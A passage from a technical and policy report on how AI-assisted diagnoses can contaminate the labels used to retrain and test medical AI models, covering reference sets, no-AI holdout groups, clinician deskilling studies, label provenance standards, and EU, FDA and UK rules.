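where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With shares of 0.067 and 0.081, n is about 5,500, so the hospital needs 11,000 readings. Even then, a change in its patients could explain the difference.

The hospital needs far fewer cases if the same readers, or the old and new models, judge one fixed set. The patient mix is then the same in both rounds, so it can't cause a difference. Only cases between the old and new thresholds, which make up 1.4% of ordinary cases, should change classification. If the readers or models are otherwise perfectly consistent, all the changes go in the same direction, and six are enough for statistical significance. A set of about 570 ordinary cases has an 80% chance of producing at least six changes.

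Using only borderline cases reduces the number needed further. If their severities are spread evenly between 1.0 and 2.0, a tenth of them lie between the thresholds of 1.4 and 1.5, and about 80 cases are enough. But readers also change their minds at random, and a retrained model ranks some cases differently. If 20% of the borderline cases change from healthy to diseased and 10% change the other way, the net shift is still a tenth, but detecting it takes about 230 cases.

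| Comparison | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Two separate samples of ordinary cases | 5,500 in each |
| One fixed set of ordinary cases, consistent judge | 570 |
| One fixed set of borderline cases, consistent judge | 80 |
| One fixed set of borderline cases, inconsistent judge | 230 |

A small set with many borderline cases can't be used to estimate how common a disease is, or what share of a model's alarms would be false in ordinary practice, because its mix of cases is artificial. It also can't reveal problems with a new scanner or a type of lesion that it doesn't contain. It becomes less useful the more it is used, because readers may remember cases, and developers who see their scores often will start to favour models that do well on it.

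The hospital also needs a way to find borderline cases without using its model. If it selects cases that score close to the model's cutoff, it will miss lesions that the model misclassifies with high confidence. It would be better to select cases on which unaided readers disagree.

### Archives from before AI

The easiest source of unassisted labels to obtain is the archive from before a hospital installed its first model. Shih's proposed "Human Vaults", separate stores of human-written records, would preserve such material. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, keeping original labels in the training data slowed the feedback loop. Cases used for training can't also serve as a reference standard, so a hospital has to decide early which ones to withhold.

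Labels become outdated, however. *A method for rapid machine learning development for data mining with doctor-in-the-loop* used death certificates from Australia's Northern Territory, written between 1980 and 2019, to identify deaths from stroke. Medical language and diagnostic methods changed over those 40 years, so any rise in the share of deaths attributed to stroke could have come from better brain scans, different wording or more strokes. An archive of biopsies has the same weakness when experts revise their definition of a disease.

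Having today's readers re-read old slides without seeing the original diagnoses solves part of the problem, because any difference between the old and new readings then comes from the readers, not the patients. But the slides come from past patients and older equipment, so good results on them don't guarantee good results on this year's cases.

The death certificate project also shows how a model can influence a test set that people label blind. For the final validation, two medical experts labelled certificates without seeing the model's answers, but the researchers had picked 50 certificates from each category that the model predicted. Equal samples are useful for comparing categories but poor for finding cases the model missed. The experts found no strokes among the 50 certificates that the model had labelled "not stroke", but that result is compatible with an error rate of about 6%. In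 an archive of more than 32,000 certificates, most of them presumably for other causes of death, that rate could mean over a thousand missed strokes.

### Panels that read new cases without AI

New readings by a panel can be both current and made without AI. The best-documented attempt to build a test set this way is the High-Throughput Truthing project, led by scientists at the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. Pathologists estimate how densely immune cells called tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes fill the supporting tissue of a breast tumour, a measure that helps to predict survival. According to the project's website, pathologists' interpretations are the most practical ground truth for this task, although they vary greatly.

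In *Pilot study to evaluate tools to collect pathologist annotations*, 29 pathologists made 7,373 density estimates for 640 regions, 10 chosen by a pathologist on each of 64 slides. The typical difference between estimates was about 4 percentage points where the average density was 10% or less, 14 points where it was 11% to 40%, and 26 points where it was above 40%.

Averaging many readers' estimates reduces random error. If two readers typically differ by 14 points, a single reader's estimate scatters by about 10 points around the group's average. Each region received about 11 estimates, so the scatter of their average is only about 3 points. But averaging can't remove an error that all the readers share.

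*Development of Training Materials for Pathologists to Provide Machine Learning Validation Data* describes how the team responded to the variation by having an expert panel review selected regions, then turning the panel's estimates and comments into a course for later readers. Such a course probably makes readers more consistent, but it also teaches them the panel's standard. If a hospital rewrites the course every few years, it could change its reference standard without noticing.

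The pilot used slides that were easy to obtain and came without other patient data. *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations* (Elfer, Gardecki and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main study began in June 2023, with defined criteria for patients and slides. Developers will be able to test their models on the finished set, but the project will track and limit its use so that they cannot tune their models to it. Elfer and colleagues also disagree with earlier advice to include only the best images, because a model in daily use will also be given poor ones.

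Rojas-Pizarro and colleagues show that a single hospital can create a reference standard without AI drafts, though theirs may not have been fully independent of the model. The two senior radiologists who outlined the eight test patients' lesions from scratch also finalised the AI-drafted outlines for the training patients, so the model could have influenced their judgement of where a tumour ends. The team also kept retraining the model until it did well enough on the test patients, which is a mild form of tuning to the test set. Eight patients is also a small sample, even with hundreds of lesions between them, because lesions in the same patient tend to look alike.

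### Patients diagnosed without the model

A hospital can diagnose a randomly chosen group of patients without the model instead of arranging extra readings. The data from this no-AI group stay free of the model's influence. Researchers developed the idea for risk scores, where an extra reading can't undo the effect of treatment on the outcome.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how large the holdout group should be for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Women with high scores can take aspirin, which lowers their risk. If the group is too small, the next version of the score will be inaccurate for everyone. If it is too large, too many women go without the score. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence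 interval of 8,100 to 12,400. A second method gave 13,300, with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring toward a group that is too large.

Under these assumptions, the best group size grows with the square root of the population. A network with four times as many patients needs a group only twice as large, so each patient is less likely to be placed in it when hospitals pool their data. These sizes are for retraining a risk score. A hospital that wants to audit its labels by comparing patients diagnosed with and without AI needs the sample-size formula for two separate samples.

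The ethical difficulty is that patients in the group lose whatever benefit the model offers. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways of choosing them:

| Who goes without the model | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen at random, without individual consent | Representative data | Patients don't know that doctors lack a score they could have had |
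| All patients at randomly chosen hospitals | Equal care within each hospital | Care depends on where a patient lives, and the hospitals may be unusual |
| Volunteers | Respects patients' choice | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the data are biased |

Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a no-AI group is defensible depends on what the model predicts. They accept one for a Scottish score that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, because family doctors have time and other information to act on. They reject one for a hospital alarm that checks for sepsis every 15 minutes, even with consent, because a missed alarm could kill a patient who is too ill to consent freely.

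Diagnosis from stored images often avoids this dilemma. A pathologist can record a diagnosis, then open the AI output and revise the report if necessary. The first reading supplies an unassisted label, and the patient still benefits from the model. The main risk is that readers take less care over the first reading when they know they will see the AI output afterwards.

A live examination can't be repeated so easily. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that four endoscopy centres in Poland tested in routine work. An AI system that marks polyps during colonoscopy switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the date determined which patients got it. The paper also cites a mammography experiment in which readers detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support,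 which gives some basis to the worry about less careful first readings.

### Later outcomes

Clear long-term outcomes, such as death, don't depend on a reader's opinion. Colonoscopy has a measure that has been tested against later outcomes, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates have fewer cancers later. To preserve that link, Budzyń and colleagues excluded another type of growth, sessile serrated lesions, because the original studies had not counted them. A later Dutch study found that these lesions matter too, so a constant definition can still be incomplete.

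For a borderline mole, outcomes are a weak anchor, because surgeons usually remove it and any answer would arrive years after the next model.

### Physical and chemical reference methods

Laboratories that measure substances in blood have a well-developed way to stop results from drifting, called metrological traceability. *Mass spectrometry based precision diagnostics* (van der Helm, Ruhaak and Cobbaert, 2025) defines it as the ability to connect a result to a higher reference through an unbroken chain of calibrations. A hospital calibrates its analyser with a material supplied by the manufacturer. The manufacturer sets that material's value using a more accurate method or a certified reference material, and ideally the chain ends at a standard unit of measurement. An international committee reviews the top-level methods and materials and lists those it endorses.

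In a chain of retrained models, an error can pass from one generation to the next without ever being checked against a fixed reference. An anchor set provides that reference if the hospital compares every generation with it directly, not just with the previous generation.

A US government programme has standardised tests including those for cholesterol and haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, according to the professional association ADLM. Traceability works well for small molecules because chemists can define exactly what they are measuring. It is harder for proteins because, as van der Helm and colleagues note, proteins with the same name can differ in structure and function. Even magnesium is ambiguous, since only part of it is biologically active and the usual test measures the total amount, which calibration can't correct.

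Most visual diagnoses have no physical standard, because a diagnosis such as "melanoma in situ" is a category and no reference material contains a known amount of it. Physical standards are worth using where they are possible. For example, a laboratory like Mayo Clinic's could mix powders of known composition and test its kidney stone models on them. But even a perfect measurement doesn't determine a diagnostic threshold. After chemists fix the scale for haemoglobin A1c, doctors still have to decide which value counts as diabetes.

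Hospitals can take a more practical lesson from laboratory quality control, in which staff measure control samples at scheduled times and some laboratories also monitor the running average of patients' results. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that monitoring the average can detect errors between the scheduled checks, but that changes in referrals, patients' ages or the season can distort it. A hospital can use both kinds of monitoring, with anchor cases as the control samples and the share of cases called diseased in place of the running average. The same changes can distort that share.

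### When unaided readers have worked with AI

Panels and no-AI groups both depend on readers being free of AI's influence when they work without it. This will become less true as more doctors use AI every day and younger ones train with it. If a reader's own standard has shifted toward the model's, their labels won't be independent of the model even when they read without it.

A Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that AI can affect doctors even when they aren't using it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 participating doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.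 The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

During the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on. This was about three points higher than in the no-AI group, but about three points lower than the doctors' earlier rate. Comparing patients with a no-AI group can measure the difference a model makes today, but not whether the doctors themselves have changed.

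The study has serious limits. It was not randomised over time, so other changes that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and eligible procedures at the four centres rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they were rushing. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, as would be expected if those rates were high partly by chance. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advising caution about blaming AI alone.

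A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of patients found to have at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the before-and-after difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy.

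The trial is less conclusive than its size suggests. Detecting a change from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 colonoscopies in each phase, by the formula for two separate samples. The experienced doctors performed about 1,050 per phase, and the inexperienced ones performed 476 in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results make a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

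The two studies may also both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect could therefore be temporary. That would be good news for doctors' skills, but less so for an anchor set, because a hospital that keeps using AI is in the same position as the Polish centres.

Other evidence is mixed or thin:

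- A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, though Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may simply have improved with time.
- Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.
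- The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after AI exposure in only one study, the Polish one.

All of these studies measured whether doctors found a growth, not how they classified it. A doctor who overlooks a polyp may have become less attentive without changing her idea of what an adenoma is. None of the studies tested whether years of AI suggestions change pathologists' idea of what melanoma in situ is.

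A fixed set can reveal such a change if experienced readers label it before the change happens. Suppose one panel reads 300 slides in 2027 and another reads the same slides in 2037, both without AI. If the later panel calls more of them melanoma, the readers' standard has moved, whether or not the model has changed. Hospitals can't postpone the first labeling, because every year it will be harder to recruit readers who trained without AI. Hospitals that don't use the model can supply independent readers for a while longer, although their staff move between jobs and follow the same guidelines as everyone else.

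### Keeping a threshold constant or improving it

In 2037, the readings from 2027 would be a good anchor for keeping the threshold constant, because they would show where experienced readers once drew the line. But that line may not have been the best one for patients. Pathologists in 2027 may call too many harmless moles melanoma, in which case a model that made their successors more restrained would be an improvement.

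In the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, the adenoma detection rate clearly declined when judged by past practice, from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the number of advanced adenomas found, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. The missed growths may therefore have been mostly small and low-risk. They could still matter, because detection rates that include small adenomas predict later cancers. The study was also too small to rule out a modest change in the detection of advanced adenomas.

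Only evidence about patients can justify deliberately moving a threshold. For borderline lesions, the strongest evidence would come from a randomised trial limited to cases between the old and new thresholds. Half the patients would receive the treatment that follows from the new diagnosis, and half the care that follows from the old one. Patients outside this range would get the same treatment under either threshold, so including them would add cost but little information. Such a trial is ethical only if experts are uncertain which option is better, as they often are when readers regularly disagree about the diagnosis.

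### A design for a hospital network

No single reference standard meets all five requirements for long, but a network of hospitals could combine several. Suppose it reads 50,000 skin biopsies a year. A workable design might look like this:

1. Before the next model goes live, the network assembles a fixed set of 300 biopsies, at least 230 of them borderline, chosen because unaided readers disagreed about them. Nine or more pathologists read every slide without AI. The network keeps each reading and doesn't drop disagreements.
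2. At every retraining, a person outside the development team runs the old and new models on the set. Developers learn only whether the threshold has moved and by how much.
3. Once a year, pathologists across the network read the fixed set without AI, and a separate group reads it with the current model's output. Comparing the two groups shows how strongly the model influences the diagnosis.
4. In a random 2% of daily cases, about 1,000 a year, the software withholds the AI output until the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis. These cases are current and representative, and no patient loses the benefit of the model. For live examinations, the network uses AI-free days instead, provided that missing the model for a day carries little risk.
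5. One or two hospitals adopt the model a few years after the others, so that some readers remain unexposed.
6. Each year, the network replaces a fifth of the fixed set with recent borderline cases from the random 2%. Some earlier panel members read the new slides alongside newcomers, which links the old set to the new one.

The fixed set then helps to distinguish causes that look the same in the archive:

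| Model's threshold on the fixed set | Unaided readers' threshold on the fixed set | Most likely explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Unchanged | The model has drifted | Correct the cutoff before launch |
| Unchanged | Moved | Readers have changed, perhaps because of a new guideline | Compare them with readers at hospitals without the model |
| Moved | Moved the same way | Readers and model are following each other, or both are following a guideline | Pause retraining on assisted labels and look for the cause |
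| Unchanged | Unchanged, but diagnoses are rising | The patients or referrals have changed, or the model is influencing readers more | Compare readings with and without AI |

If the network decides from patient evidence that a different threshold is better, a panel relabels the fixed set to match. The network also keeps the original readings so later staff can tell the deliberate change from any drift that follows.

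## Recording where labels came from, and what regulators require

If a pathologist records a diagnosis before opening the AI output, the hospital gains an unassisted label only if its software keeps that first diagnosis. Label provenance is the record of who or what set a label, with which model version and at what point in the reading. A developer needs five fields to reconstruct how a model influenced a case. For the borderline mole, they might look like this:

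| Field | Entry | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Skin model 2.1 | Which generation could have influenced the label |
| Model's output | Melanoma in situ | What the reader could have followed |
| When the reader saw the output | 10:17 | Whether the first reading was unaided |
| First reading | Severely atypical mole, 10:15 | What she would have signed without the model |
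| Final label | Melanoma in situ, 10:21 | What the next model will learn |

The viewing time and the first reading matter most, because they separate deference from independent agreement, and existing standards handle them worst.

### What existing standards can hold

DICOM, the usual format for medical images, includes structured reports in which software lists its findings in coded fields. A sample mammography report in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.17 2026c* (2026) gives a breast density finding with the algorithm's name ("Density Detector"), its version ("V3.7") and the area of the region it marked. A hospital that stores such reports has the algorithm's name and version for every scan.

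Many hospital systems exchange other health records in a format called FHIR, which the standards organisation HL7 maintains. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains how to mark AI involvement in these records. Its November 2026 working version, which is not an official publication, requires every entry that AI has influenced to carry a short code, AIAST. A fuller provenance record is optional and can name the AI system and its version, the data and instructions the system received, the time it ran and the person who verified the result.

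In July, HL7 recommended the code but did not require it. The change lets software find marked entries without searching for provenance records that may not exist. But the code doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the entry. A developer who excluded every marked entry would also lose diagnoses that a pathologist had made alone and an AI had only reworded.

Leaving an assisted label unmarked is worse. A pathologist who looks at an AI overlay and then types her own diagnosis has used AI, even though it wrote none of the text. Unless the viewing software reports that she opened the overlay, the reporting system can't add the code, and her diagnosis looks unassisted.

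The guide has no dedicated field for an unaided first reading, and the time an AI ran doesn't show when a reader saw its output. A hospital could store the first reading as a separate, earlier entry and link it to the final one. But if each hospital did this differently, developers would struggle to combine the hospitals' records.

Registry codes mostly describe the tumour. US registries also record how doctors confirmed a cancer, for example under a microscope, but not whether a person or software chose the code. SEER's software routes reports by confidence, so it is clear at the time of coding whether the software entered a code alone or a person picked it from ranked predictions. Developers can use that information only if registries keep it with the code when they share their data.

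### What hospitals keep in practice

Hospitals often record less than the standards allow. According to Radiology Today's *Imaging Informatics*, some vendors deliver AI results as screenshots or PDFs, so radiologists have to dictate the measurements into their reports. The model's measurements then enter the archive in the radiologist's words, with nothing to distinguish them from those she made herself.

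The American College of Radiology's monitoring service, Assess-AI, collects AI results and radiology reports from hospitals. Bialecki (2024), in *Assess-AI Ingest Specification*, tells hospitals to send only final reports, so the service doesn't receive preliminary readings. The ICE Community explains that the service measures how well the AI's output agrees with labels taken from the reports. This can reveal a sudden failure, such as one caused by a scanner update. But if radiologists saw the output before they wrote their reports, some of the agreement is incorporation bias.

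A hospital without case-level records of AI use may still be able to separate its labels by date. Professional guidance advises imaging departments to keep an inventory of their AI tools and versions. If the inventory includes installation dates, a developer can treat earlier labels as unassisted and later ones as possibly assisted.

### Training on labels with known provenance

The simplest use of provenance records is to exclude every assisted label. This removes the model's direct influence, but the remaining cases may be unrepresentative. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 lesions are borderline, and that pathologists open the model's overlay for 80% of the borderline lesions and 20% of the others. Only 200 borderline lesions and 7,200 others have unassisted labels, so the borderline share falls from 10% to 2.7%. The new model would have few training examples near the threshold, where they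 are most useful.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction if software handles the easy cases alone, because the cases left for unaided readers are then unusually difficult. In Kentucky, the new registry model was trained only on reports that an older filter had let through.

A developer can correct for this if the records show which cases were borderline. Counting each unassisted borderline lesion five times and each other unassisted lesion 1.25 times restores the original proportions. But any mistake in those 200 borderline labels also counts five times. The correction fails if pathologists opened the overlay for reasons the records don't show, and it can't restore a type of case that nobody read without AI.

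Instead of excluding assisted labels, a developer can give them less weight. In the example of a moving threshold, readers' own standard is 1.5, the developers' adjustment is 0.1 and the adoption weight is 0.8. If every label is assisted, the threshold settles at 1.1. Now suppose that a representative fifth of the labels are unassisted and that the readers who set them keep to their standard:

| Weight of each assisted label | Threshold in the training data settles at | Effective number of labels per 1,000 |
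|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 1.43 | 640 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 200 |

The last column uses a standard formula for weighted samples and treats all labels as equally accurate. A weight of 0.25 removes more than half of the remaining shift and keeps the equivalent of 640 labels. The best weight depends on how strongly readers follow the model and how often its corrections are right, so a developer who has measured neither can only guess at it.

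A stricter option is to keep only cases with an unaided first reading and train on that reading. This preserves the readers' own threshold and includes cases in which they later saw the AI output, but it discards the corrections that the model prompted. At Mayo Clinic, a model trained on the first readings would have learned the 62 errors that the software helped to find. The hospital also has to change its workflow so that everyone records a diagnosis before seeing the AI output.

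If the hospital has first readings for only a random sample, the developer can use them to estimate the model's influence on the rest. Suppose the model calls 1,000 lesions melanoma. In the sample, readers initially agree with the model on 70% of such lesions and switch to melanoma on two-fifths of the others. Across all 1,000 lesions, that gives 700 independent melanoma diagnoses and 120 that followed a change of mind. About 15% of the 820 signed melanomas would have been diagnosed as atypical moles without the model. The developer can train on each of the 820 labels as 85% melanoma and 15% atypical mole.

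This restores the unaided proportions without discarding any cases, but it doesn't identify the 120 changed labels, and it reverses good corrections along with bad ones. The switching rate varies with readers' experience and how the software displays its output, so the developer needs new estimates for each version. Vendors may document their training methods poorly and forbid hospitals to retrain the models they buy, as Davis and colleagues warned in 2022. A hospital could therefore keep excellent records and still not know where a purchased model's labels came from.

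### The Data Purity Standard

Shih proposes a broader record-keeping system, the Data Purity Standard, in response to the prediction that models trained on AI-written records will gradually lose information about rare diseases. Hospital software would automatically attach a tamper-evident mark to every entry written with AI help, so that developers could filter these entries out. Hospitals would also keep "Human Vaults", separate, restricted-access stores of final pathology reports, signed discharge summaries and similar documents written without generative AI. A committee in each hospital would audit its vault, and developers would train clinical language models only on records from these vaults.

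The software would add the mark when it drafted the text, so doctors would have no extra work. The mark could be a digital signature stored with the entry, or a watermark made by slightly shifting the model's choice of words. A signature works for text of any length, but a watermark needs a fairly long passage, so it could work for a discharge summary but not for a three-word diagnosis such as "melanoma in situ".

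The vault's entry rule leaves a larger gap for diagnostic labels because it excludes only generative AI. A pathologist could adopt an image classifier's diagnosis and write the report herself. Her report would qualify for the vault even though its label is AI-assisted. Hospitals could close this gap by extending the rule to any AI output that the diagnosing doctor had seen.

Shih presents the standard as exploratory and discusses several objections. Adding the marks to old systems from many vendors would be expensive, and excluding assisted entries would leave less training data. Losing that data matters less if the vault supplies only an anchor set, which needs just hundreds of cases, rather than all the training data.

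Human records also contain old prejudices, which a vault would preserve and pass on. Shih proposes auditing which patient groups the vault represents. An audit would reveal that a group has too few records, but not that doctors used to overlook illness in a group that appears in the right numbers. Finding that error requires evidence from outside the records, such as later outcomes or new readings.

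The third danger is that a hurried reviewer might certify records as free of AI-generated content without checking them, and the vault may then admit them. An automatic log of what each record's author saw while writing it would be more reliable than a doctor's signature added months later.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any such loop. Most diagnostic AI counts as high-risk because medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

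It is doubtful whether Article 15(4) covers a model that a company retrains offline. Davis and colleagues noted in 2022 that healthcare relied mainly on static models that developers update from time to time. Such a model doesn't learn while hospitals use it, so the article, read literally, would cover a model that adjusts itself after every case but not one that its developer retrains each year on the same cases.

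The article could reasonably be read more broadly. It applies to a system, and a product does continue to learn, only in larger steps, if its developer retrains it every year on diagnoses it influenced. The feedback loop is the same as in a system that learns continuously. But a company could fairly reply that each release is a fixed model, and that a signed diagnosis is a training label, not an "input". The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which could settle the question.

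The article's more general rule requires every high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance, and a feedback loop that raises a model's measured accuracy would probably not look like a disruption.

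Article 10, on training and test data, is a better fit. It applies to any high-risk system that developers train on data, whether or not the system continues to learn. Developers have to document where the data came from and how people labelled them, and to look for biases that could harm health, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. Doing this carefully almost requires asking whether the labellers had seen an AI output. But Article 10 doesn't list the fields to record, so a developer might write only "labelled by certified pathologists" and consider the duty met.

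The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for a developer who retrains on a five-year archive. The rule also doesn't specifically require the logs to record when a reader saw the output.

#### When the duties apply

These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed their start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the wording on feedback loops.

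Models already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the first copy of a type and model was on the market by then, later copies are exempt too. It isn't clear whether retraining counts as a significant change if the architecture stays the same and only the threshold moves. If it doesn't, a company could launch a model in 2027 and retrain it on assisted labels for years without falling under Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in many public hospitals, have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

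The duties could also become narrower before they apply. EU law now allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where device law gives equivalent protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify these cases. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the device-law reform in early December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

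An amendment, the new Article 4a, exceptionally allows but does not require hospitals to process sensitive personal data, including health data, to look for harmful bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and may not pass it to others. A hospital network that wants to share an anchor set and keep it for decades therefore needs another legal basis.

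### Change control plans in the United States

The US rules address offline retraining more directly. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to market an AI device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. The plan must describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

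The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version of non-binding guidance that the agency first finalised in December 2024. It recommends that manufacturers explain how they will collect and annotate new data, how they will determine the reference standard, and what will trigger retraining. It also recommends that they test each update on representative data that is kept separate from the training data and that developers cannot access.

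Keeping test data separate from training data prevents developers from tuning a model to the test, but doesn't make the labels independent of earlier models. A company could set aside 2,000 slides from this year's archive, never train on them, and still test an updated model against diagnoses that its current model influenced. As in the example of 1,000 patients, such a test could favour the old model over a better successor.

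A reviewer could catch labels influenced by AI by checking the plan's reference standard. Having three pathologists read each slide without AI output would prevent the problem, but relying on "the final diagnosis in the pathology report" would not. If the FDA routinely asked whether the people who set the test labels had seen an AI output, manufacturers would have a strong reason to record where their labels came from.

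### Work on drift in the United Kingdom

The paper on drift by Rotalinti and colleagues, from the expert group at the UK regulator, the MHRA, is a consensus statement and creates no legal duties. They cite CheXpert, a tool that extracts labels from radiology reports, as one source of inconsistent labels, since it can misread ambiguous wording as "No Finding". They also note that using a sepsis model can change patients' physiology, doctors' orders and the relationship between the data and the label at the same time.

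The group recommends that staff investigate drift in stages, checking first whether performance has deteriorated, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally how people assign the labels. This order works for most faults but badly for labels influenced by AI, because an investigator who finds no deterioration may never examine how the labels were assigned. The paper does, though, also advise scrutinising unexpected improvements.

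The paper also illustrates how warning and action limits work, with measured drift returning to zero after each intervention. If the intervention is retraining on recent labels, it resets the baseline, so a gradual shift might never reach the action limit.

### Which duties would catch an influenced label

Suppose a company now has the pathologist's melanoma diagnosis in its archive and uses labels like it to retrain its model offline and to test the new version.

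| Duty or recommendation | Would it catch the label? |
|---|---|
| EU Article 15(4), on feedback loops | Doubtful for offline retraining, likely for a model that learns during use |
| EU Article 15(3), on declaring accuracy | No, if the company measures accuracy on the same labels |
| EU Article 10, on training and test data | Probably, if the company checks what the readers had seen |
| FDA advice to keep test data separate | No |
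| FDA advice to describe the reference standard | Yes, if the plan requires readings without AI |
| UK expert group's staged check for drift | Only if staff also examine unexplained improvements |

These rules apply mainly to companies that sell medical devices. Software that codes reports for a cancer registry doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, so it probably falls outside device law in all three jurisdictions. A company that trains a diagnostic model on registry codes would still have to account for its data, but no device regulator requires the registry to keep the records the company would need.
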